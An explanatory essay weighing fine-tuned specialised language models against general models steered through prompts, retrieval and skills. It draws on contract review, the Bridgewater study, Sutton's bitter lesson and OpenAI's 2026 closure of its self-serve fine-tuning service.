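# Specialised and General Language Models: Will Fine-Tuning Displace Adaptation Through Context?

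## Two ways to fit a language model to a job

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next, one fragment at a time. Companies use these models to answer customers, write software and check documents, but few can use a model exactly as its developer ships it, because each company has its own standards and procedures. A law firm, for example, can have the model trained further on the firm's work, which changes the numbers inside the model. Or it can leave those numbers alone and change the text that goes in with each request, called the context. People who build and buy these systems disagree about whether further training will displace context as the normal way to adapt a model, and many of the most vocal sell one of the two approaches.

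### How a general model comes about

A neural network passes its input through layers of connected nodes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a weight as the strength of one connection. Large models have billions of these numbers. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed, so the model uses the same ones for every request until someone trains it again.

A model's context window is the most text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The instructions, documents, conversation so far and growing answer must all fit in this window. None of this text changes the model's weights, so a firm's software must supply the information again each time the model needs it.

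Developers produce the weights in two phases. In pre-training, they run an enormous body of text through the network and adjust the weights so that it gets better at predicting each next token. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. As *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) points out, it may continue a question with another question, because questions often follow questions in the training text. Post-training trains it to answer. Developers first continue the next-token training on a smaller set of curated dialogues in which an assistant replies well (supervised fine-tuning). They then let the model produce answers and adjust the weights toward those that score highly (reinforcement learning). The scores come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right.

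The result is a general model, which is trained for a wide range of tasks and served with the same weights to all its users. The most capable general models publicly available at a given date are called frontier models. The developer of a general model has therefore already fine-tuned it for all users. The dispute is about further training for one task, domain or company, which produces a specialised model. The model that this further training starts from is called the base model, though some authors use that term only for a model that has just been pre-trained.

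### From a line of instruction to new weights

Suppose a firm wants a model to review incoming contracts by the firm's own rules. One rule sets the firm's standard cap on a supplier's liability at twelve months' fees, though the firm will accept eighteen and negotiate over six. Anthropic's *Legal* plugin, an add-on for its Claude models, does a similar job. It checks contracts clause by clause against a customer's "playbook", the document in which a legal team writes down its standard positions. The figures in this example come from the sample rules in Anthropic's *contract-review skill*.

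The shallowest method is to write the rule into the prompt. It takes a minute and needs no data. It works less well for things lawyers know but have never written down, such as how hard to push a supplier they will need again next year.

For those, the firm can put examples in the prompt, each consisting of a clause, an associate's comment on it, and the redline (the marked-up replacement wording). Anthropic's *Organize your legal workflows using Projects* recommends adding completed reviews so that the model can match a firm's commenting style and severity judgments. Researchers call this few-shot prompting, or in-context learning.

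An archive of thousands of old agreements will not fit in a prompt. With retrieval, software searches the archive for passages relevant to the current contract and adds only those to the prompt. Anthropic's *Claude per il settore legale* (2026) announced connectors to the document systems where law firms keep these archives, and several of the connectors return only what the person asking has permission to see. Fine-tuning can't restrict information by user in this way, because everyone who uses the model has access to whatever the training put in its weights.

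A connector is one kind of tool, which is a program the model can call while it works. A written skill packages tools with instructions. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes it as a folder containing a file of instructions and, if needed, reference documents and scripts. At the start, the context window holds only the name and description of each installed skill. When a contract arrives, the model opens the full instructions, then any other file the job requires. It can run a script without loading the script's code into the context window.

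The contract-review skill is about 10.6 kilobytes of plain English. Following it, the model looks for the firm's playbook, works out which side of the deal the user is on, and reads the whole contract before flagging anything, because a limit in one clause can reduce the risk in another. Then it rates each clause green, yellow or red. It rates a six-month cap yellow, which calls for a redline and a fallback position. If there is no playbook, the model uses general commercial standards and notes this in the review. Anthropic made the skill format an open standard in December 2025. That month, the software developer Willison (2025) listed Cursor, GitHub and VS Code among its adopters and noted that OpenAI had added skills to the documentation of its coding tool, Codex.

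None of the methods so far changes the model's weights, and together they are called in-context adaptation. If the firm's standard moves from twelve months to eighteen, somebody edits one document and every colleague who shares it gets the new rule. Anthropic sells access to a general model. On its pages, it explains how the method works but gives no measure of how well it works, and it tells customers to have licensed attorneys review all the output.

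Training starts with past clauses, each paired with the review the firm approved. The lightest way to use them is to train an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the original weights stay fixed. One copy of the base model can then serve many firms, with each firm's adapter loaded when its contracts come up. The best-known type of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, which is more expensive and carries a greater risk of forgetting, the loss of abilities the model had before.

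The word "fine-tuning" covers both of these. In *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026) catalogue 48 ways of adapting a model and complain that authors use the term for updating the whole model, for training with some layers frozen, and for adapters. This ambiguity can have legal consequences. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model may take on duties like those of a provider under the EU's AI Act, but Afdideh and colleagues point out that the Act does not define fine-tuning technically.

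Besides choosing which weights to change, the firm has to choose what to train on. In supervised fine-tuning, each step makes the approved redline a little more probable. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, describes a repeated cycle of sampling several answers to each prompt, scoring them with a grader, and shifting the weights toward the high scorers. In its worked example, which resembles the contract firm's case, a model must say whether a fictional company's security policy covers a customer's question, answering "yes", "no" or "needs review" with a short explanation. Half the score is an exact match on the verdict, and the other half is a second model's rating of the explanation. The second model has the policy in its prompt, but the model in training gets only the question, so it can learn about the policy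 only through the scores.

The contract firm could build the same thing, with one check on the colour of the flag and another on the redline. OpenAI suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples. It also says that experts working separately should agree on the answers, and that the model must already succeed some of the time, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. Before paying for any training, the firm should find out whether two of its lawyers would give the same clause the same colour. The firm would also need another supplier. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and active customers can start training jobs only until January 6, 2027.

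The training examples can come from a model instead of lawyers. In distillation, a model learns to reproduce the outputs of another model, or the outputs it produced itself when given extra context. The firm could have a frontier model review ten thousand contracts with the playbook in its context window, then train a cheaper model to produce the same reviews without the playbook.

Continued pre-training, the deepest form of adaptation, resumes next-token training on a large body of text from the field, such as millions of pages of agreements and case law, before any training on the task. It might improve a model's general command of contract language, but it would do little to teach the twelve-month rule, which the model would still have to get from examples or a line in the prompt.

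These methods can be used together. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemma-2 models on prompts that contained worked examples, then supplied examples again when using the models. With 30 examples available for each of 23 hard reasoning tasks, the largest model averaged 72.3% correct, compared with 62.6% for fine-tuning alone and 64.6% for examples alone. However, the models generally got no written instructions, so the result has little bearing on what a good playbook can do.

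### From one model per task to one model for many

Between 2018 and 2020, nearly everyone who adapted a language model did it by training. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) described a Google model pre-trained on 3.3 billion words, with 340 million weights in its larger version. To use it, a developer added one output layer and trained all the weights on labelled data for the task, producing a separate fine-tuned copy for each task. Fine-tuning took little compute compared with pre-training. Devlin and colleagues reported that anyone could reproduce their results from the pre-trained model in at most an hour on a single Google Cloud TPU, a specialised chip. Getting labelled data was harder, as the training sets in their main group of tests ranged from 2,500 to 392,000 examples.

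A contract firm in 2019 would have wanted one such copy to find liability clauses and another to grade them, each trained on its own labelled data. Neither copy could have written the redline, because BERT was built to classify text and pick out passages.

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) credits OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, with showing that one language model could take on several tasks with no update to its weights. GPT-2 was not good at them, and got only 4% right on one set of factual questions. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and a context window of 2,048 tokens. The window held about 1,400 words, which is too few for Anthropic's contract-review skill but enough for 10 to 100 short examples.

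"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested GPT-3 on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, with 32 examples per task in the prompt and no fine-tuning. GPT-3 averaged 71.8. A BERT model fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples averaged 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system at the time averaged 89.0. On one task, judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than chance.

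With prompting, GPT-3 scored slightly higher than a two-year-old specialised model, but it had some 500 times as many weights and was still 17 points behind the best specialised model. Brown and colleagues chose not to fine-tune GPT-3, so their results leave open how much fine-tuning would have improved its score. Prompting changed practice because one set of weights could now serve many tasks, and trying a new task took an afternoon of writing examples instead of a labelling project.

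### What "displace" could mean

A prediction that specialised models will displace general ones could refer to their share of tokens processed, spending, applications, or distinct sets of weights in use. These shares can differ so much that both sides of the debate could cite the same company as evidence. A hypothetical company might have ten applications, nine of which prompt one general model. The tenth screens every incoming message with a specialised model that costs a twentieth as much per token and processes 80% of the company's tokens. That model accounts for a sixth of the spending, a tenth of the applications and half of the sets of weights.

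The count of separate sets of weights is the easiest of the four measures to inflate. A vendor that trains an adapter for each of a thousand client firms has added a thousand specialised models but may have barely changed the other three measures. The count is still the measure that matters to anyone who has to test models, since each new set of weights may behave differently. Specialised models can also lose share while their sales grow. If total spending quadruples while spending on specialised models doubles, their share of spending halves.

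"Specialised" is also often confused with "small" and with "open-weight", which describes a model whose weights others can download, run and train further, subject to its licence. The three properties are independent. OpenAI lists its Codex and deep-research models as specialised variants, but their weights are closed. (It retired several of them in July 2026 and directed users to a general model, GPT-5.6 Sol.) GPT-5 nano is small but general. DeepSeek-V3.2 is open-weight, general and very large.

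The newsletter Gradient Flow's *Specialized AI Is Getting Easier to Build* shows how the ideas merge. It gives three reasons why teams tire of renting a general model: each fix to a prompt breaks something else, costs rise with use, and the provider may raise the price, retire the model or become a competitor. It then turns to companies that train and own specialised models. But only the trouble with prompts is an argument for specialised weights as such. High running costs are a reason to want a smaller model, specialised or not. Fear of the provider is a reason to want weights one can keep, and a firm with no other worry could download a general open-weight model and prompt it without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a provider's own platform doesn't reduce the risk of losing the model. OpenAI, for example, set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo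 that its customers had fine-tuned.

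## The case for many specialised models

People who expect specialised models to take over usually start from how software uses language models. Someone chatting with Claude may ask about anything, but a program that sorts insurance claims sends much the same request thousands of times a day. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a research group at the chipmaker NVIDIA, builds a detailed argument on this difference. It predicts that small models will do most of the language work in agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in steps, calling tools as they go.

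### Most calls are narrow

"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" defines a small model as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device fast enough to serve one person's agent. In 2025 that covered most models with fewer than 10 billion weights. The paper argues that such models are already capable enough for the work agents do, suit it better than large models, and cost less for the vast majority of calls.

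Developers of agents write long prompts to confine a general model to a few of its skills. Belcak and colleagues reason that if the agent needs only those skills, a small model fine-tuned for the same prompts should be enough. The model's output often goes to other code, which fails if the data format changes, and a model trained on a single format is less likely to change it. Developers can also log every call the agent makes and use the logs as training data. The group suggests collecting 10,000 to 100,000 examples this way, removing personal data, sorting the calls into recurring tasks, and fine-tuning a small model for each task.

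"Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI" estimates that specialised small models could reliably handle about 60% of the model calls in MetaGPT, an agent that imitates a software company, 40% in the workflow tool Open Operator, and 70% in Cradle, which operates a computer through its screen. These figures are guesses from reading what each agent does, and nobody tested them by swapping the models. The evidence that small models are capable enough is also indirect. It consists mostly of benchmark scores for small models trained for general use, so it supports using small models more than it supports specialising them.

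One counterargument the paper lists is that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation, however narrow the task. The paper responds that the studies behind this claim leave out fine-tuning, that letting a small model reason for longer takes little compute, and that agents break problems into steps so simple that deep understanding adds little.

The last reply depends on someone having split the problem into smaller tasks. Alexei Novikov, a reader whose letter NVIDIA published, wrote that more and more people see reasoning models as an alternative to workflows built this way. Belcak agreed that some people argue this, but answered that small models can reason too. Still, if one general model plans and does a whole job in a single run, there are fewer separate calls to hand to a specialised model.

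Another counterargument is that a provider can keep its hardware busy by pooling everyone's requests to one general model, while a specialised model may sit idle between its owner's requests and still need staff to run it. Belcak and colleagues call this view valid and the question unsettled, though they expect better scheduling software and falling set-up costs to help specialised models. They also accept that large models may keep their lead because the industry has already built its tools and data centres around them.

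NVIDIA's commercial interest here is mixed. The paper cites the company's own small models and its software for serving them. But as The Economist noted in *Faith in God-like large language models is waning*, the paper also raises questions about the heavy spending on cloud infrastructure, much of which pays for NVIDIA's chips.

Baseten has a commercial interest in specialised models, because its business is training and hosting custom models. Two of its staff, O'Neill and Jayasekara (2025), claim in *Amnesiac generalist behemoths are not the future of language models* that 80% of companies use language models in production for only one to three core tasks, but they give no source for the figure.

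### How general are general models?

In *The Michael Scott Paper Company of AI*, O'Neill (2026) calls generalisation probably the strongest argument for the big AI companies. As they apply reinforcement learning to a wider range of tasks, their models' skills may carry over to tasks outside the training, and a general model may eventually be good enough for most company work without any fine-tuning.

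The AI researcher and educator Andrew Ng doubts that skills carry over so easily. His *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General* describes how developers improve a model once they have used up the open web. To make it better at one programming language, or at a niche in healthcare or finance, they find or generate relevant data, then clean and paraphrase it. To teach it to use a web browser, they build simulated environments in which it repeatedly practises a narrow set of tasks. People learn these skills from far less text and practice. On this account, much of what looks like general ability is a long list of abilities that developers trained separately.

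If so, developers have good reason to pay first for abilities that many customers want, and one insurer's claims procedure will be a low priority. Ng does not draw this conclusion. In the letter, Ng accepts that models generalise to a limited degree and predicts that piecemeal work will keep producing rapid progress. Everything the developers add also goes into a model that anyone can rent. Ng's argument therefore explains why general models have gaps, but a gap will last only if filling it requires something the developers can't get.

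O'Neill thinks many company tasks that look like tests of reasoning actually require specific knowledge. Handling an unusual insurance claim, for example, may require knowing the insurer's policy wording, the state's rules and the client's past claims. Using illustrative numbers, O'Neill says that general training takes a model "from 0 to 70" and specialisation takes it from there to 95, where a company can stop checking every answer. O'Neill also argues that reinforcement learning methods are public, so whatever they do for a frontier model they can also do for an open-weight model trained on a company's own cases. Novel scientific research is an exception, and O'Neill expects the frontier developers to win there, at least for a while.

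### What a company knows and the public does not

The most-cited example of private knowledge comes from the hedge fund Bridgewater. Its researchers wanted a model to pick out the documents worth an investor's time, and they describe the work in Thinking Machines' *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (2026). To Bridgewater's investors, a story about Donald Trump insisting that he owns Greenland is irrelevant, but one about stocks falling after he threatens China with tariffs matters a great deal. The investors find these judgments easy but struggle to explain how they make them.

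With a bare description of each task, frontier models were right about half the time. Instructions written by the experts raised their accuracy to the mid-70s, and automatic prompt-tuning added nothing. The researchers concluded that a prompt can convey only what experts can put into words, whereas a model can learn the rest by training on the experts' decisions. Their fine-tuned open-weight model scored 84.7%, against 78.2% for the best frontier model. The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* cautions that the comparison was not independent. Thinking Machines sells Tinker, the service Bridgewater used to train the model.

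However, context can include retrieved records and worked examples as well as written instructions. The law firm CMS's *Small but mighty* (2026) calls retrieval more of an "add on" than a way to make a model generalise better in a field, but reports no test of this. Bridgewater's researchers do not say whether the frontier models saw any of the investors' labelled examples. Their result is good evidence that there is a limit to how much instructions can help on these tasks, but weaker evidence of such a limit for context in general.

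The first training labels came from outside contractors, and many were wrong. The researchers trained a model on those labels, looked for documents where it disagreed with them, and sent only those documents to Bridgewater's investors for a ruling. A company that wants the same result needs its experts' time as well as its existing data.

AI developers can buy expertise too. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, trained a specialised model called Tenet with Fireworks AI, which sells training and hosting for custom models. According to Fireworks AI's *Post training Kimi K3 with Harvey for long horizon legal work*, Tenet completes almost twice as many unseen tasks on Harvey's legal benchmark as its base model. GMagazine reports that the training data were synthetic, public or supplied by human experts, and that Harvey used no customer data. Specialisation can therefore improve a model's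 performance without private records, and a frontier developer could assemble similar data for its next general model.

The advocates' best reply is that a developer can hire lawyers or economists but can't hire away Bridgewater's investment staff or see what they decided last week. Companies also have a reason not to share this kind of information. As The Decoder notes, a company that gives its best data to a frontier developer may end up competing with a product built on it.

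### Renting the same model as everyone else

In March 2026 the software company Intercom launched Apex, a specialised model for its customer-service agent, Fin. Its chief executive, Eoghan McCabe, argued that a company using the same off-the-shelf general model as everyone else has "no durable differentiation" (quoted in Tunguz, 2026, *Would you choose one software over another*). The developer Laurie Voss had made a similar case the previous autumn in *2026 is the year of fine-tuned small models*, writing that companies building on the same frontier models could compete only through their interfaces and prompts. O'Neill and Jayasekara say that a rival can copy a prompt in an afternoon, but can't copy a model that has spent six months learning from a company's customers.

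But the context can also hold a company's own data. A rival that copied a law firm's prompt would still lack the firm's archive. The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026) reports that Nadella sees a firm's intellectual property in how it combines many models with its data or with context engineering, which means carefully choosing what a model reads. If the data make the difference, a company can differentiate itself without training anything. And if two rivals fine-tune on data that both can buy, neither gains much over the other, so the argument from differentiation is only as strong as the argument from private data.

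Voss conceded that there used to be no point in spending millions on a fine-tuned model that the next frontier release would make obsolete within months, but gave two reasons to think this was changing. The first was an impression that each new frontier model improved less on the last, but the models released in 2026 have not supported that. The second reason, that fine-tuning had become far cheaper, holds up better. A company that can retrain cheaply can repeat the work on each new base model, so it doesn't need its lead to last.

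### Tuning for a profession or for a firm

Reports of specialised models that match frontier models in medicine or law go back years. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor (2026), in *هل تهدد نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأصغر شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى؟*, the Arabic edition of a July 2026 Financial Times article, point out that these models had often matched only the previous generation of frontier models. Their example is an earlier project in which Harvey and Fireworks had the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 attempt legal tasks, discarded the wrong answers and trained it on the right ones. The trained model matched the frontier at about an eleventh of the cost. Days before the results were published, Anthropic released a new Opus model that took back the lead.

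Some advocates of specialised models argue that tuning a model for a single firm may be different from tuning one for a whole profession. The next general model can learn much of what a profession knows, since it trains on vast amounts of public data and can reason its way to similar answers, but it can't learn judgments that a firm keeps secret. They liken a frontier model to a capable intern, and a firm's own model to an employee who has spent years learning how the firm works.

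The reasoning is sound, but there is little evidence that such a lead lasts. Bridgewater had published only the month before. Thinking Machines reports that GPT-5.4 was only marginally more accurate than GPT-5.2 on the fund's tasks, which suggests that general progress was not closing the gap quickly. But this compares only two releases from one company, and OpenAI has released stronger models since. A better test would be to run the same tasks on each new frontier model for a few years, with the investors' examples in the prompt.

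The thesis also depends on whether staff cooperate. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor ask whether people will help train a model on expertise that took them decades to build if they suspect their employer will then let them go. They expect the answer to vary with the balance of trust and power in each workplace.

### Owning the weights

The remaining argument is about control over prices, updates and private data. O'Neill and Jayasekara complain that a provider's update can make a carefully tuned prompt perform worse overnight. Privacy matters too. Novikov's letter to NVIDIA says that many financial institutions cannot send personal data or business secrets to an outside model at all. Nadella argues that customers pay for intelligence twice, once in money and again in the knowledge they reveal to make the model useful, as Fast Company Middle East reports. (Microsoft would like those customers to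 build on its own cloud, and The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of a small number of AI systems* says that Nadella is "arguing his own book".)

The argument grew stronger in June 2026, when the US government briefly forced Anthropic to cut off its two most advanced models. Days later, Nadella said that a test of a company's sovereignty is whether it can easily switch general models, according to The Stack's *Microsoft CEO warns over concentrated AI model dependency hollowed out firms*. But a company that keeps its know-how in prompts and documents may pass that test more easily than one that has fine-tuned a model. In *AI Models Are the New Rebar*, Dubach describes custom fine-tuned models as the one meaningful source of lock-in, because customers can't move them between providers.

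A company that fine-tunes a model on a closed provider's platform depends on that provider to host it. A company that has downloaded its weights can take them to any host, though it must still retrain if it wants a better base model. Prompting a general open-weight model gives the same control, so ownership is an argument for specialisation only because open-weight models are weaker than the best closed models. Fine-tuning can make up the difference on the tasks the company cares about. O'Neill similarly argues that open-weight models need only be good enough for a given job once trained for it.

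Companies that choose this approach still depend on others to release good base models. Bridgewater used Qwen and Harvey used Kimi, both Chinese models, and Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor ask whether this exposes firms to a new geopolitical risk. A foreign government can't recall weights that a company has already downloaded, but a developer can decline to release the next version. In July 2026 Thinking Machines released an American alternative, Inkling, an open-weight model designed for customisation and available for fine-tuning on Tinker. But Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the final phase of Inkling's training used data generated by other open models, including Kimi K2.5.

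## The case for general models steered through context

People who expect general models to stay dominant doubt that an agent's calls are as narrow as they look. They also argue that hand-made specialisation has a poor record in AI, that fine-tuned models are expensive to keep up to date, and that anyone who wants a cheap model can already rent a general one. Their case gained some support in May 2026, when OpenAI began closing the fine-tuning service it had promoted for almost three years.

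### Narrow tasks and broad judgment

Miessler (2026) argues for general state-of-the-art (SOTA) models in *Why I Believe in SOTA Models Over Custom Ones*, using examples from everyday office work. Labelling email, writing reports and searching a network for intruders all look like specialised jobs, but smarter and more experienced specialists do them better because most such tasks draw on general experience of life. For instance, an email asking the accounts department to pay a supplier into a new bank account may be routine or fraudulent, and telling which takes some knowledge of how businesses and fraudsters behave.

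Miessler presents this as an intuition held since 2023 and reports no tests. The argument is also a stronger case for using capable models than for leaving them untuned. A company can fine-tune a capable model, as Bridgewater did, and keep much of the model's breadth if the training causes little forgetting.

The argument is stronger against Belcak and colleagues' plan to give most of an agent's calls to small models. If filing email sometimes requires broad knowledge, a small model will tend to fail on the unusual messages. A company most needs to get those messages right, but its logs contain few of them to train on.

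### What the bitter lesson says about fine-tuning

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the historical argument for general methods in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin", because computation keeps getting cheaper. During a single research project, a team has a roughly fixed amount of computation, so building in human knowledge of the problem looks like the best way to improve results. A few years later far more computation is available, and a general method that can use it performs better. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

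On this view, a company that fine-tunes a model for its own field is repeating the old mistake while frontier developers use large amounts of computation to train the next general model. The medical and legal models that later general models overtook are consistent with this view.

But Sutton was warning about knowledge that researchers put into a system by hand. Sutton argued that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should build in only methods that can discover ideas about space, objects or symmetry, rather than simple versions of the ideas themselves. Fine-tuning is such a method, as Bridgewater's project showed. A playbook that lawyers write rule by rule is closer to what Sutton criticised so, read literally, the essay counts against detailed prompts more than against training.

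A weaker version of the lesson does apply. A company's set of examples grows slowly while the computation behind general models grows fast, so each new general model should need those examples less. The company can train each new model on the same examples, but then it has to pay for training every time.

Sutton thinks the lesson applies to general language models too. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, summarised in Web Directions' *Richard Sutton*, he suggested that systems that learn from experience may overtake language models because language models depend on imitating people.

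### The cost of keeping a tuned model current

tianpan.co's *Your Fine-Tune Is a Fork You Have to Maintain* compares a fine-tuned model to a fork, a private copy of someone else's software with changes of one's own. Making the copy is cheap. But whenever the original developers release a new version, the owner has to redo the changes or fall behind.

An adapter works only with the exact base weights it was trained on. The owner must train a new one for the next model, which is impossible if nobody kept the training data. The owner also has limited time to use each adapter. Microsoft's Azure cloud guarantees a generally available model version for at least twelve months, and a serious fine-tuning project can take three to six of those months before the model handles any real requests.

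When a new base model comes out, the owner of a fine-tuned model can retrain on the new base, keep the old model, or drop it and prompt the new one. An article on tianpan.co proposes measuring how much better the tuned old model performs than the prompted new one, and abandoning the tuned model when that advantage is worth less than a year's upkeep. In its example, a tuned model that beat last year's base model by fifteen points of accuracy might beat this year's by only three. This comparison omits retraining, which might recover some of the lost twelve points, though only a trial would show how many.

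Context is easier to carry over. Arize's *The end of fine-tuning* argues that a good harness, meaning the prompts, tools and tests around a model, survives the retirement of the model, while a fine-tuned model does not. Engineers can change a harness in minutes, and colleagues can read exactly what changed. (Arize sells software for testing and monitoring such systems.)

Even so, a prompt may need work after the move to a new model. OpenAI warns in its advice on GPT-6 Astra that the model may delegate less to helper agents than a developer wants and may test small coding changes more broadly than necessary. It is also more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification. A company with hundreds of prompts would have to check them all for such effects, though rewriting a paragraph of a prompt is still much less work than training a model.

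Customers could also find it harder to switch providers. *The Cost of Overfitting the Harness* (2026) points out that the big developers now train their models for their own harnesses, which makes the models less adaptable to other harnesses. Customers could once train those habits out by fine-tuning. Without that option, the article predicts, frontier models will resemble appliances more than general platforms, though they may be more reliable.

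The maintenance argument is strongest against models that customers tune on a provider's platform, because a company that has downloaded the model's weights can skip new releases until one is worth retraining for.

### Cheap models that are still general

Advocates of specialised models often argue that they cost less. Miessler answers that general models come in several sizes. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude as Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, from largest to smallest. He expects companies to run most of their work on small general models with good context, as the abilities of the best models keep getting cheaper.

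OpenAI's prices show how wide the range is. In August 2026, ChangeRadar's *OpenAI* recorded GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, while GPT-5.4 mini cost 15% as much for both. OpenAI's choice of replacements also supports Miessler. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as a replacement for both GPT-4o, its flagship of 2024, and the tiny GPT-5 nano.

This shows that a cheap model need not be specialised, but not that a cheap general model will be good enough for a given job. When only the expensive model passes a company's tests, the company can pay for it or train the cheap one until it passes too. *Model optimization*, a guide that OpenAI is moving into its legacy documentation, lists as one reason to fine-tune that a small model can excel at one task for which a larger model would cost too much.

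### OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service

OpenAI long stood out among the big developers for its support of fine-tuning. It opened self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and by April 2024 it reported that thousands of organisations had used the service to train hundreds of thousands of models. That August, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) promised further investment in customisation. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes a 2025 report in which the company compared an ordinary GPT model to a store-bought suit and fine-tuning to a tailored one.

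On May 7, 2026, OpenAI told developers that it was winding the service down. According to its timetable, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start. On July 2, OpenAI also stopped new training by organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. Active customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027.

In practice, models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep working until the day their base models shut down. OpenAI says in its notice that they will run until their base models are "deprecated", which is confusing because the company normally uses that word for a model that still works but has a shutdown date.

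Most customers who fine-tuned OpenAI's models will soon lose access to them. OpenAI set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini, the latter being the only model it offered for reinforcement fine-tuning. On October 14, it announced that the other models in its fine-tuning guide, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, would shut down on January 14, 2027. A customer who trains a model on the last permitted day will have about a week to use it, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity after the shutdown. OpenAI gave three months' notice, although it promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. The announcement gives no reason for the shorter period.

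In an email that Sawers quotes, OpenAI said it was ending fine-tuning because newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones. It said prompting was now cheaper and faster, so it was seeing "fewer use cases that require fine-tuning".

That explanation covers only some of the uses OpenAI had recommended. Better instruction-following removes much of the need to train a model to produce a certain format. But OpenAI's guide also says that fine-tuning lets a customer use more examples than a context window can hold, shorten its prompts, and avoid sending sensitive examples with every request, and better instruction-following provides none of these benefits.

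Customers raised similar objections on OpenAI's developer forum. In *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one wrote that general models are never accurate enough for every profession. Another, who used a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to create fictional characters, said that a prompt with retrieval could not keep a personality consistent. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer asked whether the money spent on training had been wasted, and another complained of "huge hikes" in the prices of new models. The complaint about prices has some basis, since GPT-5.5 costs twice as much per token as GPT-5.4. The customers gave no measurements to support their complaints about quality, and a 2026 model with a good prompt might meet some of their needs.

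### Why OpenAI may have done it

OpenAI's statement implies that demand for fine-tuning had fallen, but the company gave no usage figures. Its fine-tuning service also offered no base model released after April 2025. A customer in May 2026 therefore had to choose between a tuned GPT-4.1 and an untuned GPT-5.5, and may have preferred GPT-5.5 because it was a much better model. The case for low demand would be far stronger if OpenAI had offered fine-tuning on GPT-5.5 and few customers had used it.

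Some customers still used fine-tuning heavily. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its own cloud, extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini there and reported that hundreds of customers had put trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions. That is a lot of text, though hundreds of customers is a small number for Microsoft. Sawers notes that Google also kept offering managed fine-tuning of Gemini, and Amazon of Claude.

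A shortage of computing capacity could also explain the decision. Latent Space's *The End of Finetuning* (2026) suggests that it would make sense in an extreme shortage of chips, and places fine-tuning among the side projects OpenAI was cutting that year, after the video generator Sora. While customers depend on tuned versions of an old model, OpenAI has to keep hardware ready for it. The company has given this kind of reason before. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* reports that it routinely retires little-used models in ChatGPT to free resources for newer ones. Low demand and scarce capacity are compatible explanations, since a company short of chips will cut its least-used services first.

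OpenAI's closure of its fine-tuning service is weak evidence that fine-tuning has failed, because the company was closing tools for in-context adaptation at the same time. In June 2026 it announced the end of its reusable prompts, its Agent Builder and its platform for testing models' answers. Those closures don't suggest that prompting has failed. Together, the closures do support the maintenance argument, because customers could copy their reusable prompts into their own software but can't take fine-tuned GPT weights to another host.

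Some critics see a commercial motive in OpenAI's decision to end its fine-tuning service, but lock-in is unlikely to have been the main reason. Fireworks AI (2026), which sells fine-tuning and hosting, responded to the news by warning that customers of closed platforms are "renting" their intelligence from a landlord who sets the terms. A few days before the announcement, Latent Space (2026) had described how a developer could steer users toward its own agent by training a model to perform well only inside that agent. OpenAI may well want to do this, but fine-tuned models lock customers in more firmly than prompts do, so ending the service gave up some of its hold on them.

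Safety work may have added to the cost of the service. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* explains that the company tests every newly tuned model in 13 categories of harm and blocks any that fail too often. OpenAI has not given this as a reason for closing the service.

Low demand and scarce capacity together best explain the evidence. If so, OpenAI decided that letting ordinary customers tune ageing models was no longer worth the hardware and staff. The decision is much weaker evidence of how well a tuned current model would perform.

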